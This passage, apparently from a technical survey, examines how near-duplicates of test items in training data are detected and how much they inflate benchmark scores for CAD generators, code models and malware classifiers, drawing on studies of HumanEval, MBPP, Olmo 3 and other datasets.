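Even with several views, the 0.99 threshold needs testing on labelled pairs. An embedding summarizes the whole picture, so adding a small hole may barely change the embedding. Two large, detailed plates could easily score above 0.99 even if they function differently.

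### Combining the tests

*IndustryForge-27B* uses a hash of the normalized script to check about 18,000 CadQuery samples, and a geometry filter based on Chamfer distance to check another 30,000 samples, which control commercial CAD programs such as SolidWorks and Inventor. The hash misses copies of a part built in a different way, such as the second version of the plate. The geometry filter could catch that copy, but the CadQuery samples don't go through it. The filter's stated purpose is also to keep the training shapes varied, which doesn't by itself keep them different from the test shapes.

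Using several tests together would catch more near-duplicates than any one alone. A tester could first use hashes to find exact copies, which takes very little computation, and then look for candidates with similar proportions, face counts or shape embeddings, even if their names differ. DeepCAD's split of 90% for training and 5% for testing gives about 1.4 billion training-test pairs, too many to compare in detail. For the remaining candidates, software can align the two solids and subtract each from the other. Subtracting the drilled plate from the plain one leaves a single cylinder, 10 mm across and 10 mm high. A person or an LLM judge can recognize that as a missing hole, while an IoU of 0.987 could equally come from a plate that is slightly too thick.

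The last step still needs a written definition of what counts as the same part. Kabisov and colleagues, for example, checked by hand all of the roughly 300 clusters that their shape embeddings produced. The calibration set should include test parts rebuilt with different commands, rotated, mirrored and resized, along with hard negatives such as the plain plate.

### What the "Novel" percentage measures

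Papers on CAD generators often report a "Novel" score, the percentage of generated models whose construction sequences don't appear in the training set after rounding to six bits. A companion score, "Unique", is the percentage that appear only once among the generated models.

*Hierarchical Neural Coding for Controllable CAD Model Generation* (Xu, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2023) compared three generators trained on the DeepCAD dataset, including an earlier one also called DeepCAD. Each produced 10,000 models. In a separate test on more complex models, with at least three extrusions, seven people judged whether a generated model looked more realistic than a real one from the dataset. The last column gives the share of generated models that most of them judged more realistic, where 50% would mean that people couldn't tell the difference.

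| Generator | Novel | Unique | Judged more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD | 91.7% | 85.8% | 38.7% |
| SkexGen | 99.1% | 99.8% | 46.9% |
| Hierarchical coding | 93.9% | 99.7% | 49.2% |

A generator could beat all three systems' high Novel scores by filling in one template at random. After scaling, a plate with a hole has five free numbers: its width and thickness, and the hole's radius and two coordinates. With 64 levels each, they allow 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Even if only a tenth of these make valid plates and all of the roughly 160,000 training models are different plates of this kind, a random valid plate would match a training model about 0.15% of the time. The generator would then get a Novel score of about 99.85% without producing a new kind of part.

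A generator also gets credit for a new model when it builds the same solid in a different way, such as by producing the second version of the plate when the training set contains only the first.

Invalid sketches can raise a generator's Novel score. When Xu, Willis and colleagues tested generators on 2D sketches, DeepCAD had a Novel score of 97.45% and SkexGen 83.54%. But many of DeepCAD's sketches had lines that crossed or outlines that didn't close. These all counted as novel because the training set contains no such sketches.

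A match isn't proof of memorization either. A plain box has only two free numbers after scaling, which allows at most 4,096 combinations at six bits each, so a generator that makes many boxes will repeat some training boxes by chance. This may explain part of DeepCAD's lower score, since Xu, Willis and colleagues found that it mostly produced single-extrusion models.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. DeepCAD's score for complete models was 87.0% in the 2022 SkexGen paper and 91.7% in the 2023 comparison. *AutoBrep* rounds to four bits instead of six and, to save time, compares its output with only 50,000 randomly chosen training models. Its training set has up to about 900,000 solids, so the sample would include the source of a copied solid only about 5.5% of the time. *AutoBrep* reports a Novel score of 99.8%, so 0.2% of its output matched a model in the sample. If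 each copy had one source, the true share of copies could be nearly 4%.

Comparing a generator with simple retrieval is a better test of whether it goes beyond its training data. Xu, Jayaraman and colleagues made this comparison for a system that completes partly built models. Their baseline searched the dataset for the partial models with the smallest Chamfer distance to the user's input and returned the finished versions. In the examples they show, the retrieved models fit the input less closely and were less varied than the generated ones. This is some evidence that the generator can adapt designs, but a few examples can't establish how often it succeeds. To support a claim about new designs, the Novel score could compare geometry instead of exact sequences. An evaluator would align each generated solid with its closest training solids and count it as novel only if the remaining difference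 matters under the chosen definition.

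## Searching a training corpus for rewritten test tasks

In 2023, Yang and colleagues introduced the LLM decontaminator, a procedure for finding rewritten test tasks in a large corpus. It embeds every test task and every training item, retrieves the k training items closest to each task, and uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is a rewrite of the task. With 1,000 test tasks and k = 10, GPT-4 checks 10,000 pairs, regardless of the size of the corpus.

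They also measured how much training on rewritten tasks can raise a score. Their main coding test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks from OpenAI. A language model rewrote each task with different names, style and implementation, and tried again if an overlap check still matched it to the original. They then trained CodeLlama, Meta's open coding model, on the rewritten tasks.

| Training data | CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B on HumanEval |
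|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Original test tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks rewritten in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Tasks translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Tasks translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |

After training on the Python rewrites, the 7B model scored slightly higher than GPT-4's 67.0%. Even training on the C translations added about 12 points to each model's score on Python tasks. This is an extreme case, because every test task had a rewritten copy in the training data. The experiment also included no unseen tasks, so it can't show whether the models learned these particular answers or became better at short Python tasks in general.

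Yang and colleagues tested the judge on 100 pairs of original and rewritten tasks and 100 random pairs. Its F1 score was 0.995 for Python rewrites and at least 0.97 for translations into C and JavaScript. The better of two embedding models scored 0.94 for Python and less than 0.8 for the translations. A 10-gram check scored 0, as expected, because the rewriting procedure had rejected versions that an overlap check could catch. The two tasks in a random pair are easy to tell apart, so these results give little evidence of how the judge handles tasks that are closely related but different.

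The same procedure found rewritten HumanEval tasks in several public datasets. It matched 26 of the 164 tasks (15.9%) in a 2.4 GB sample of the data used to train StarCoder, an open coding model. It matched 21 (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model. One HumanEval task is to sum the numbers from 1 to n, and its solution is a single call to Python's sum function. CodeAlpaca contains the same task, solved with a loop.

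### An overlap search of StarCoder's data

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searched far more of StarCoder's training data, but selected candidates by text overlap. It compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with 46 million Python, Java and C/C++ files, a total of 1.7 trillion pairs. MinHash flagged about 6,700 pairs as having a Jaccard similarity above 0.7. Two people labelled each flagged pair, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed 1,950 duplicates.

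On average, 4.8% of the tasks in a Python benchmark had a duplicate, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. More than half of the Python average comes from QuixBugs, a set of 40 faulty programs. StarCoder's data included a copy of its entire repository, so its rate was 100%. The average for the other 35 Python benchmarks is about 2.0%. (The entry for APPS also seems to contain an error. It lists 108 duplicated tasks out of 10,000, which is 1.1%, but gives the rate as 10.8%. With 1.1%, the overall Python average would be 4.5%.)

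Zhou and colleagues found duplicates of only three HumanEval tasks, while Yang and colleagues found 26 in a small sample of StarCoder's data. Much of the difference probably comes from the search method. Zhou and colleagues used MinHash to compare each short task with a whole file, which would rarely flag a rewritten solution. But no one reported checking all 26 of Yang and colleagues' matches by hand, so some may be false. People did label Zhou and colleagues' matches by hand, so three is a reliable minimum, but not a reliable estimate of the total.

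An overlap search can still show how benchmarks get into training data. Zhou and colleagues traced many duplicates to repositories of solutions to LeetCode problems, a popular source of programming exercises. They also found duplicates of 55.7% of the BigCloneBench samples they checked, most of them from a single repository. A language model tested as a clone detector on BigCloneBench may therefore have been trained on much of the code, though not necessarily on the labels.

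### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the embed-retrieve-judge approach to Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They searched for duplicates of 257 MBPP tasks and 468 CodeForces problems as follows:

1. They embedded about 260 GB of text, consisting of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.
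2. For each test task, they retrieved the 100 closest texts in each of five datasets. In a separate search, they drew 100 at random from the closest 0.1%.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those it flagged.

The embedding step took about two days on eight Nvidia H100 processors, according to an earlier draft, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026). Covering all of the pretraining data would take about 100 times as long. Because of retrieval, the judge had to read only 46,800 pairs per dataset, although the corpus's roughly 350 million texts form 164 billion pairs with the CodeForces problems alone.

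The search found semantic duplicates for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and every MBPP task. These shares depend on k, the number of top-ranked matches the judge checks for each task. When it checks only the closest matches, the shares fall to 28.4% for CodeForces and about 90% for MBPP. Yang and colleagues checked only the closest match when they searched CodeAlpaca, so they may have missed many duplicates. A tester can plot the share of duplicated tasks against k and increase k until the curve levels off.

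Sampling 1% of the pretraining data also leaves many duplicates undiscovered. If a task has D duplicates in the full data, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^D

This is about 10% for D = 10 and 63% for D = 100. The sample works well for common exercises such as those in MBPP, but it provides little information about a task with only a few copies.

The search also found exact copies, which an overlap check should have caught. The Olmo team used ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, to evaluate Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the puzzles, with solutions, in the data for the last stage of post-training. Olmo 3's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. The published overlap check evidently missed these puzzles or didn't cover them.

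Spiesberger and colleagues tried published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. These methods might remove a larger share from a raw corpus, because the Olmo team had already searched its data for shared 13-grams and may have removed the easiest cases. But the result shows that another overlap check on the cleaned data would achieve little.

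Overlap checks are still used on this data. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a self-training method for reasoning, compares its own documents with about 2.15 million of Olmo 3's post-training examples. The check used MinHash and a second pass for short texts contained in longer ones. It found no leakage at the chosen thresholds, but it could not rule out rewritten tasks.

### How far to trust the matches

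One false match is enough to mark a test task as contaminated, and in its test on 190 hand-labelled pairs the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated texts with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

The judge alone would therefore report false duplicates for nearly every task in a benchmark that had no real ones. If the second judge reduced the error rate to 0.1%, each task would still have about a 10% chance of a false match.

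False positives alone cannot explain the MBPP result, where about 90% of tasks had a duplicate among the closest matches. Even with one match from each of the five datasets, a 5% error rate would falsely mark only about 23% of tasks as having a duplicate.

The CodeForces result is less certain because most of its duplicated problems had no duplicate among the closest matches. The judge correctly rejected all 23 unrelated pairs in the hand-labelled CodeForces sample, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. Even a 1% error rate over 46,800 unrelated pairs would produce 468 false duplicates, and the search ended with 1,150 confirmed pairs in total.

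Spiesberger and colleagues argue that their counts are probably too low, because the judge missed some pairs in which the training problem contained the test problem. They would be right if the judge raised almost no false alarms, but the sample is too small to show this.

The definition also affects the counts, especially for CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues used another language model to sort all the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 1,200 of the MBPP pairs by how they matched.

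| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite question, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training task is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The last category is the most debatable, because recognizing which algorithm fits an unfamiliar problem is often a large part of the work in a programming contest. One MBPP task, for example, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but only once someone notices that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1.

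About 27% of the CodeForces pairs, or 312, are reworded, translated or nearly verbatim tasks. If each pair belonged to a different problem, they would cover 67% of the benchmark, but the true share is probably much lower because some problems have several duplicates.

A matching task may also come with a wrong answer. The judge's instructions for MBPP were to compare the tasks and ignore the code. In one CodeForces problem, two players take turns eating cakes, and the task is to find how many the first player can eat. The training data contains the same problem with an incorrect program. The program returns 0 when there is one cake, although the first player can always eat it, so a model that memorized this program would fail the test.

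Running the code can also miss real duplicates. MBPP has a task on the volume of a sphere, and one confirmed duplicate is a C function that multiplies (4/3) by πr³. C drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so 4/3 becomes 1 and the function gives the wrong volume. An execution test would reject the pair. But Python keeps the fraction, so a model that copied the formula into Python would pass the MBPP task.

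Judging every candidate with a large model can be expensive. Spiesberger and colleagues used their judge's labels to train two smaller models to do the same job. On pairs held back from training, the MBPP version found 89% of the duplicates with 98% precision, and the CodeForces version found 84% with 97% precision. These figures measure agreement with the original judge, so the smaller models may have learned its mistakes too. Precision would also be lower in a real corpus, where duplicates are rarer than in the test pairs, a quarter of which were duplicates.

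### Do rewritten duplicates raise scores on other tasks?

Finding a duplicate doesn't show that it affected a model's score. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's 7B Instruct model on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves. Because this training included no duplicates of items in the second half, any gain there is spillover from training on duplicates of the first. As a control, they also tested the model on a second benchmark from a similar field, to see whether any gain extended beyond the original benchmark.

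For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded the prompts and wrote alternative Python solutions, which had to pass the benchmark's tests. For ZebraLogic, the changes were rewording the puzzle, shuffling its clues and replacing its categories, such as colours with shapes. The third benchmark, MuSR, contains 250 long murder mysteries built from logical outlines. An older OpenAI model wrote new stories from the same outlines, sometimes after changing details that didn't affect the answer.

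The table gives accuracy in percent. "Similar items" are texts from Olmo 3's data that were close to the benchmark by embedding but weren't duplicates.

| Benchmark and control | Extra training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, with HumanEval | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | rewritten duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar items | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |
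| ZebraLogic, with ARC Challenge | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | similar items | – | 22.9 | – |
| MuSR, with True Detective | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | rewritten duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | similar items | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |

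On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the tasks they copied. Rewritten duplicates helped less on the seen half but added 7.2 points on the unseen half. That gain is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points if the two measurements were independent.

The HumanEval score rose by even more, 11.7 points. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that stay within one benchmark, and they acknowledge that MBPP doesn't follow this pattern. That may be because the model learned from Claude's solutions, which had a comment above every line, and became a better programmer in general. Training on new tasks with solutions by Claude would help separate that effect from the effect of duplication.

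Rewritten duplicates gave no benefit on ZebraLogic, and duplicates with all three changes lowered accuracy by nearly 9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too unlike the test. About half of the benchmark was also already in the model's training data, so the model had trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles before the experiment. Prior exposure also affects the MBPP experiment.

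Spillover was clearest on MuSR, where accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves, whether the duplicates were exact or rewritten. After training on exact copies, the two halves differed by only 0.6 points, so a tester who compared them might conclude that contamination had hardly mattered.

### The estimated natural rate

In those experiments, the extra training consisted entirely of duplicates. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in Olmo 3's data. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts to an MBPP task were duplicates, which gives

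0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or four duplicates of each test task per 10,000 training examples. They call this conservative. But if it held for all 257 MBPP tasks, the duplicates would make up about 10% of the data, unless many texts each duplicated several tasks. That seems high for a general corpus, though less so for post-training data with many coding exercises.

They applied this rate to MuSR, which has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Each training set had 10,000 examples. In the contaminated version, 500 of these were rewritten duplicates, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. A third version used exact copies instead. The table shows accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data.

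| Model | Clean data | Rewritten duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Rewritten duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 9.9 to 11.4 points, and all three differences were statistically significant. The earlier draft's abstract gave a gain of 13 to 19 points, although its main text already had the lower figures.

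The result for Olmo 3 is weaker than the others. After five passes, the contaminated model was no better than the clean one on unseen items. A gap appeared later, partly because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated model's final score was only 5 points above the clean model's score after five passes.

Before training, these three models also scored between 49.8% and 55.1% on the unseen half, close to the 50% expected from guessing, since each mystery has two suspects. A more capable model has less room to improve. Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer among the strongest models, scored 91.6% on the full set.

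### What this implies for code

The experiment at the estimated natural rate gives only indirect evidence about programs, because the rate came from MBPP but the test used prose mysteries, all written to the same kind of outline. Coding tasks may differ more from each other, so duplicates of some might help less with the rest. The only direct evidence on code is the MBPP experiment, where the data consisted entirely of duplicates and the gain on unseen tasks was small and uncertain. Running the natural-rate experiment on a new coding benchmark, with no known duplicates in the corpus, would be a better test.

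It is also unclear whether the gains on unseen mysteries depend on duplication. The clean training data contained no MuSR-style mysteries, while the contaminated data contained 500, so the model could have improved just by practising that kind of problem, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with other benchmarks. Exact copies offer the same kind of practice but didn't help Olmo 3 on unseen items, which counts against this explanation. However, they helped Qwen3.5 as much as rewritten duplicates did. They also included only 125 different stories instead of 500, so the lack of variety may explain the Olmo 3 result. There was no comparison with training on 500 newly generated mysteries that don't duplicate any test item. If those produced the same gain, removing duplicates from the training data would not remove the spillover.

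The controls can't establish how far the gains extend. Olmo 3 scored near chance on True Detective, so a flat score there doesn't rule out carryover. The contaminated version of Qwen3 improved slightly on True Detective. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

No independent group seems to have repeated the natural-rate experiment, and related studies use exact copies. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) added copies of a mathematics test to the pretraining data of models with up to 344 million parameters. Scores rose, but they attribute the gains to memorization rather than generalization. This fits the finding that exact copies of MBPP tasks barely helped with other tasks, but it does not fit the large spillover from exact copies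 on MuSR. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes a way to estimate what a contaminated model would have scored without contamination. Its simulations also cover only exact duplicates, and it leaves paraphrases to future work.

The effect may also fade in longer training runs. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports experiments with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, in which even 144 repetitions of a test example could lose their effect when the training data exceeded five times the amount usually considered optimal for the model's size. Modern models are commonly trained on that much data, so duplicates from early in pretraining may matter less than the experiments on Olmo 3 and Qwen suggest. Duplicates in post-training data come near the end of training, so their effect has less time to fade. A tester who can't search the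 whole corpus should probably start with the post-training data.

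## Measuring how far near-duplicates raise scores on code

Counting the duplicated items in a test doesn't show how many points they added to a score. Suppose that 30% of the items have a near-duplicate in the training data, and that a model solves 90% of those and 50% of the rest. Its reported score is

0.30 × 90 + 0.70 × 50 = 62%

The model scores 62% overall and 50% on the clean items, a difference of 12 points. This difference measures the inflation only if the model would also have solved half of the duplicated items without seeing copies. But people copy popular exercises more, and these are often easy. If a cleanly trained model would solve 65% of the duplicated items, which make up 30% of the test, it would score 0.30 × 65 + 0.70 × 50 = 54.5% overall, and the true inflation would be 7.5 points.

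Spillover has the opposite effect. If training on the duplicates also added 10 points on the other items, a clean model would solve only 40% of those. Its score would be 0.30 × 65 + 0.70 × 40 = 47.5%, so the inflation is 14.5 points. In general,

inflation = c · (q − d) + (1 − c) · s

where c is the share of duplicated items, q the model's accuracy on them, d the accuracy that a clean model would have on them, and s the spillover. A tester can measure c and q directly, but d and s depend on a model that may not exist. Researchers estimate them in four ways, each with its own source of error.

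| Method | What can distort the estimate | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Compare duplicated with clean test items | duplicated items may be easier or harder; spillover raises the clean items too | test a model trained on other data |
| Remove the duplicates and retrain | less training data; a different mix of test items | retrain on sets of equal size |
| Relate accuracy to similarity with the training data | common kinds of program may be both easier and more similar | compare items of equal difficulty |
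| Train with planted duplicates | too many copies, or copies that are too exact; extra training data | replace other data instead of adding to it, and vary the number of copies |

All four also depend on the detector. Duplicates it misses count as clean items and raise accuracy on the clean group, which makes the inflation look smaller.

### Copied files on GitHub

In 2017, Lopes and colleagues mapped copied code across 4.5 million GitHub projects containing more than 400 million files. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 70% of the code consisted of clones of older files. Splitting such a collection at random puts copies of many files in both the training and test sets.

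Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured how near-duplicates affect test scores. The method compares the names and literal values in two files and counts the files as duplicates if the Jaccard similarity is at least 0.8 for distinct items and at least 0.7 when repeats are included. Allamanis inspected 200 of the reported pairs, and all were true duplicates. However, the method would miss a copy with renamed variables.

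In ten datasets used to train models of code, between 4.7% and 68.7% of the files or functions were surplus copies, even though the datasets' creators had tried to remove exact duplicates. Splitting one large Java dataset at random would leave 24.1% of test files with a copy in the training set, compared with 8.9% if each project's files were kept together.

Allamanis then trained models on data that included duplicates and scored them on the test set with and without the files that also occurred in training. The last column of the table shows how models trained without duplicates scored on the remaining test files. BLEU measures how many n-grams a generated text shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

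| Task | Copies in test | Copies removed from test | Also removed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token (accuracy) | 55.1% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| Predict the next token, names only (accuracy) | 17.7% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Predict text strings, with another model (accuracy) | 43.9% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| Name variables (accuracy) | 55.0% | 34.4% | 29.4% |
| Name functions (F1) | 51.0% | 44.7% | 46.0% |
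| Write documentation (BLEU) | 13.9 | 12.3 | – |

The paper's headline figure, that duplication can inflate scores by up to 100%, comes from the second row, where accuracy doubles from 8.6% to 17.7%, a gain of 9.1 percentage points. About 24% of the test files had a copy in training. If copied and clean files contain similar numbers of names, the model must have correctly predicted roughly 46% of the names in the copied files to reach 17.7% overall.

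Some of that difference may arise because many of the JavaScript duplicates were configuration files, whose contents could be easier to predict. The last column shows whether the copies also improved results on clean files. They made almost no difference to next-token prediction and slightly lowered the score for function naming. But for variable naming, removing the copies from training lowered the score by another 5 points. Allamanis suggests that this model suffered from having less data, but spillover could have caused the same drop.

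Duplicates can also distort comparisons between models. When Allamanis increased the size of the next-token model, the gap widened between its scores with and without duplicates. A larger model can therefore beat a smaller one partly because it memorizes more.

### HumanEval and MBPP

Riddell and colleagues compared tasks with and without similar training code on two benchmarks. They studied StarCoderBase, trained on the Stack, and CodeGen-NL and Pythia, both trained on an older collection, the Pile. They counted a task as having similar training code if its reference solution scored 100 against at least one training program on either the text comparison or Dolos.

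| Model and benchmark | Tasks with a match | Solved, with a match | Solved, no match | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B, MBPP | 20.8% | 71.2% | 33.8% | 41.6% |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B, HumanEval | 18.9% | 64.5% | 22.6% | 30.5% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B, HumanEval | 12.2% | 60.0% | 8.3% | 14.6% |

The simple comparison gives an inflation of 6 to 8 points in each row. To see whether the matched tasks were easier, Riddell and colleagues took the 104 MBPP tasks with matches in StarCoderBase's training data and gave them to CodeGen-NL, whose training data had matches for only two of them. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of these tasks and 19.6% of the whole benchmark, which implies about 21.7% of the other tasks. The matched tasks were therefore about 10 points harder for it.

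This allows a better estimate. If those tasks were also 10 points harder for StarCoderBase, it would have solved about 23.6% of them without a match. The inflation would then be

0.208 × (71.2 − 23.6) ≈ 9.9 points

instead of the 7.8 that the simple comparison gives. This is only a rough figure, because CodeGen-NL solved just 12 of the 104 tasks and the gap in difficulty might not be the same for a stronger model.

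The check doesn't work on HumanEval because 16 of the 20 tasks with a match in the Pile also have one in the Stack, so neither model can serve as a clean comparison for the other. The matched tasks may simply be easy ones with short, common solutions.

Some of the matches are also false. Dolos gave a score of 100 to a function that counts the values at or below zero, when the task was to count the positive numbers in a list. True matches don't always help the model either. StarCoderBase failed the task "find the closest smaller number than n", even though the reference solution is n − 1 and similar code occurs at least ten times in the training data. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the model may have trouble connecting such simple code with any particular description.

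StarCoderBase solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP tasks with the most similar training code and 22% of the tenth with the least similar. Solution length probably doesn't explain this gap, because longer solutions didn't score systematically higher or lower on similarity. Common types of program could still explain some of it, if they are both easier to write and more similar to other code.

The estimate also depends on the similarity threshold used to remove tasks. Removing the HumanEval tasks with a similarity score of 100 lowers StarCoderBase's result from 30.5% to 22.6%. Removing those above 90 lowers it to 15.2%, but removing those above 80 leaves only 60 tasks, of which it solves 20.0%. The apparent inflation is therefore 7.9, 15.3 or 10.5 percentage points.

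Since then, it has become harder to find clean items for this kind of comparison. Spiesberger and colleagues, for example, searched Olmo 3's training data and found no MBPP task that could count as clean. Current models are also much stronger than StarCoderBase, so duplicates have less room to raise their scores on easy tests. If a model would solve 95% of the duplicated tasks without any copies, and these tasks make up a fifth of the benchmark, memorizing them can add at most one percentage point to its score. Larger effects are more likely on difficult tests, including repository-level repair tests such as SWE-bench.

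### Retraining at matched size

In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) used a cleaner design on compiled programs. Some security researchers turn each byte of a malicious program into a grey pixel, then train an image classifier to recognize the program's type or family. Variants of the same program can produce nearly identical images.

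Larson and Leach counted two images as near-duplicates if their perceptual hashes differed in at most 4 of 64 bits. Images that look alike have similar perceptual hashes. They then trained a classifier on an ordinary random split and on a split of deduplicated images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on each split and the drop between them with a 95% interval.

| Dataset | Test images with a near-duplicate in training | Random split | Deduplicated | Drop in points |
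|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | not reported | 63.4% | 52.9% | 10.5 ± 2.2 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 ± 1.9 |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.1 ± 2.5 |
| Virus-MNIST | not reported | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5.3 ± 2.0 |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.7 ± 1.0 |
| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 ± 0.6 |

Larson and Leach conclude that four datasets with substantial leakage lost 5.3 to 10.5 points, while two with little or no leakage, Dumpware10 and Malimg, lost no measurable amount. But their audit found that a third of Malimg's test images had a near-duplicate in training. A better explanation for Malimg is that the classifier recognizes nearly every image anyway, so d is almost as high as q in the inflation formula and even a large c adds very little.

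Deduplication also shrank the training sets, by more than half in the case of MaleVis, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. To test this, Larson and Leach fixed a test set and removed every near-duplicate of its images from the remaining data. They then trained models on equal numbers of images, either all distinct or drawn at random with their duplicates. The models trained with duplicates were never significantly more accurate. Training on all the remaining images, up to 2.3 times as many, changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. Extra copies of training images therefore didn't help models classify new images, so the smaller training sets didn't cause the drop in accuracy.

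Deduplication also changed the mix of test images. In MaleVis, the largest class grew from 12.9% to 29.4% of the test set. Larson and Leach therefore also calculated a version of F1 that gives each class equal weight, and it fell measurably on the same five datasets.

They also estimated the inflation without retraining, by comparing accuracy on leaked and clean images within the same test. To allow for differences in difficulty, they weighted the clean images to match the mix of families among the leaked ones. On the published splits, accuracy on leaked images was 22.0 points higher for MalNet-Tiny and 15.8 points higher for MaleVis. Multiplying these gaps by the shares of leaked images gives an inflation of about 8 points for each, fairly close to the drops of 8.4 and 6.1 points after retraining. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either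 result alone. However, these are image classifiers, and a model that writes programs might respond differently.

The number of near-duplicates in a dataset depends on the form in which a model receives the data, as MOTIF shows. MOTIF's creators had already removed duplicate programs. When Larson and Leach described each program by a list of measured features, only 2.2% had a near-duplicate, and removing these didn't lower accuracy. When the same programs were represented as images, 19.7% had a near-duplicate.

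Preparing source code for a model can also create duplicates. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) reports that one tool's preprocessing introduced 25.6% duplicates in one dataset and 22.1% in another, though both had less than 1% beforehand. Repeating the duplicate search on the model's final input is therefore safest.

### Duplicates between pre-training and fine-tuning data

Code models usually learn from a large general dataset first (pre-training) and then from a smaller one for a particular task (fine-tuning). Removing duplicates from the smaller dataset doesn't help if its test items are also in the larger one. Hernández López and colleagues compared CodeSearchNet, a common pre-training dataset, with five fine-tuning datasets. CodeSearchNet contained duplicates of 22.8% of the items in CodeTrans (translation from Java to C#), 15.0% in Python-150 (documentation and code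 search), 13.8% in TL-CodeSum (Java summaries) and less than 5% in the other two.

To measure the effect, Hernández López and colleagues pre-trained two versions of each model, each on about 129,000 pieces of code. The two versions shared 100,000 pieces. The first version's other 29,000 pieces were duplicates of fine-tuning items, while the second's were unrelated code. The researchers fine-tuned both versions in the same way and tested them on the same items, all of which the first version had already seen.

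The table shows how many points higher the first version scored. LoRA and prefix tuning are kinds of fine-tuning that need less compute. They leave the original model's parameters unchanged and train a small number of new ones.

| Task (measure) | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# (BLEU) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Python documentation (BLEU) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Java summaries (BLEU) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
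| Python code search (mean reciprocal rank, 0–100) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With full fine-tuning, only the last two differences were statistically significant. Hernández López and colleagues think updating every parameter may erase part of what the model memorized. Prefix tuning preserves more of it, and on translation it gave by far the largest gain. Since 22.4% of the translation test items had a duplicate, an 11.3-point gain on those items would raise the overall score by about 2.5 points.

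The experiment may overstate the effect in real models. Its 29,000 duplicates made up 22% of the pre-training data but are less than 0.5% of CodeSearchNet's 6.4 million pieces of code. The results also don't cover rewritten programs, because each duplicate had to share most of its names and literals with the test item.

### Vulnerability detection

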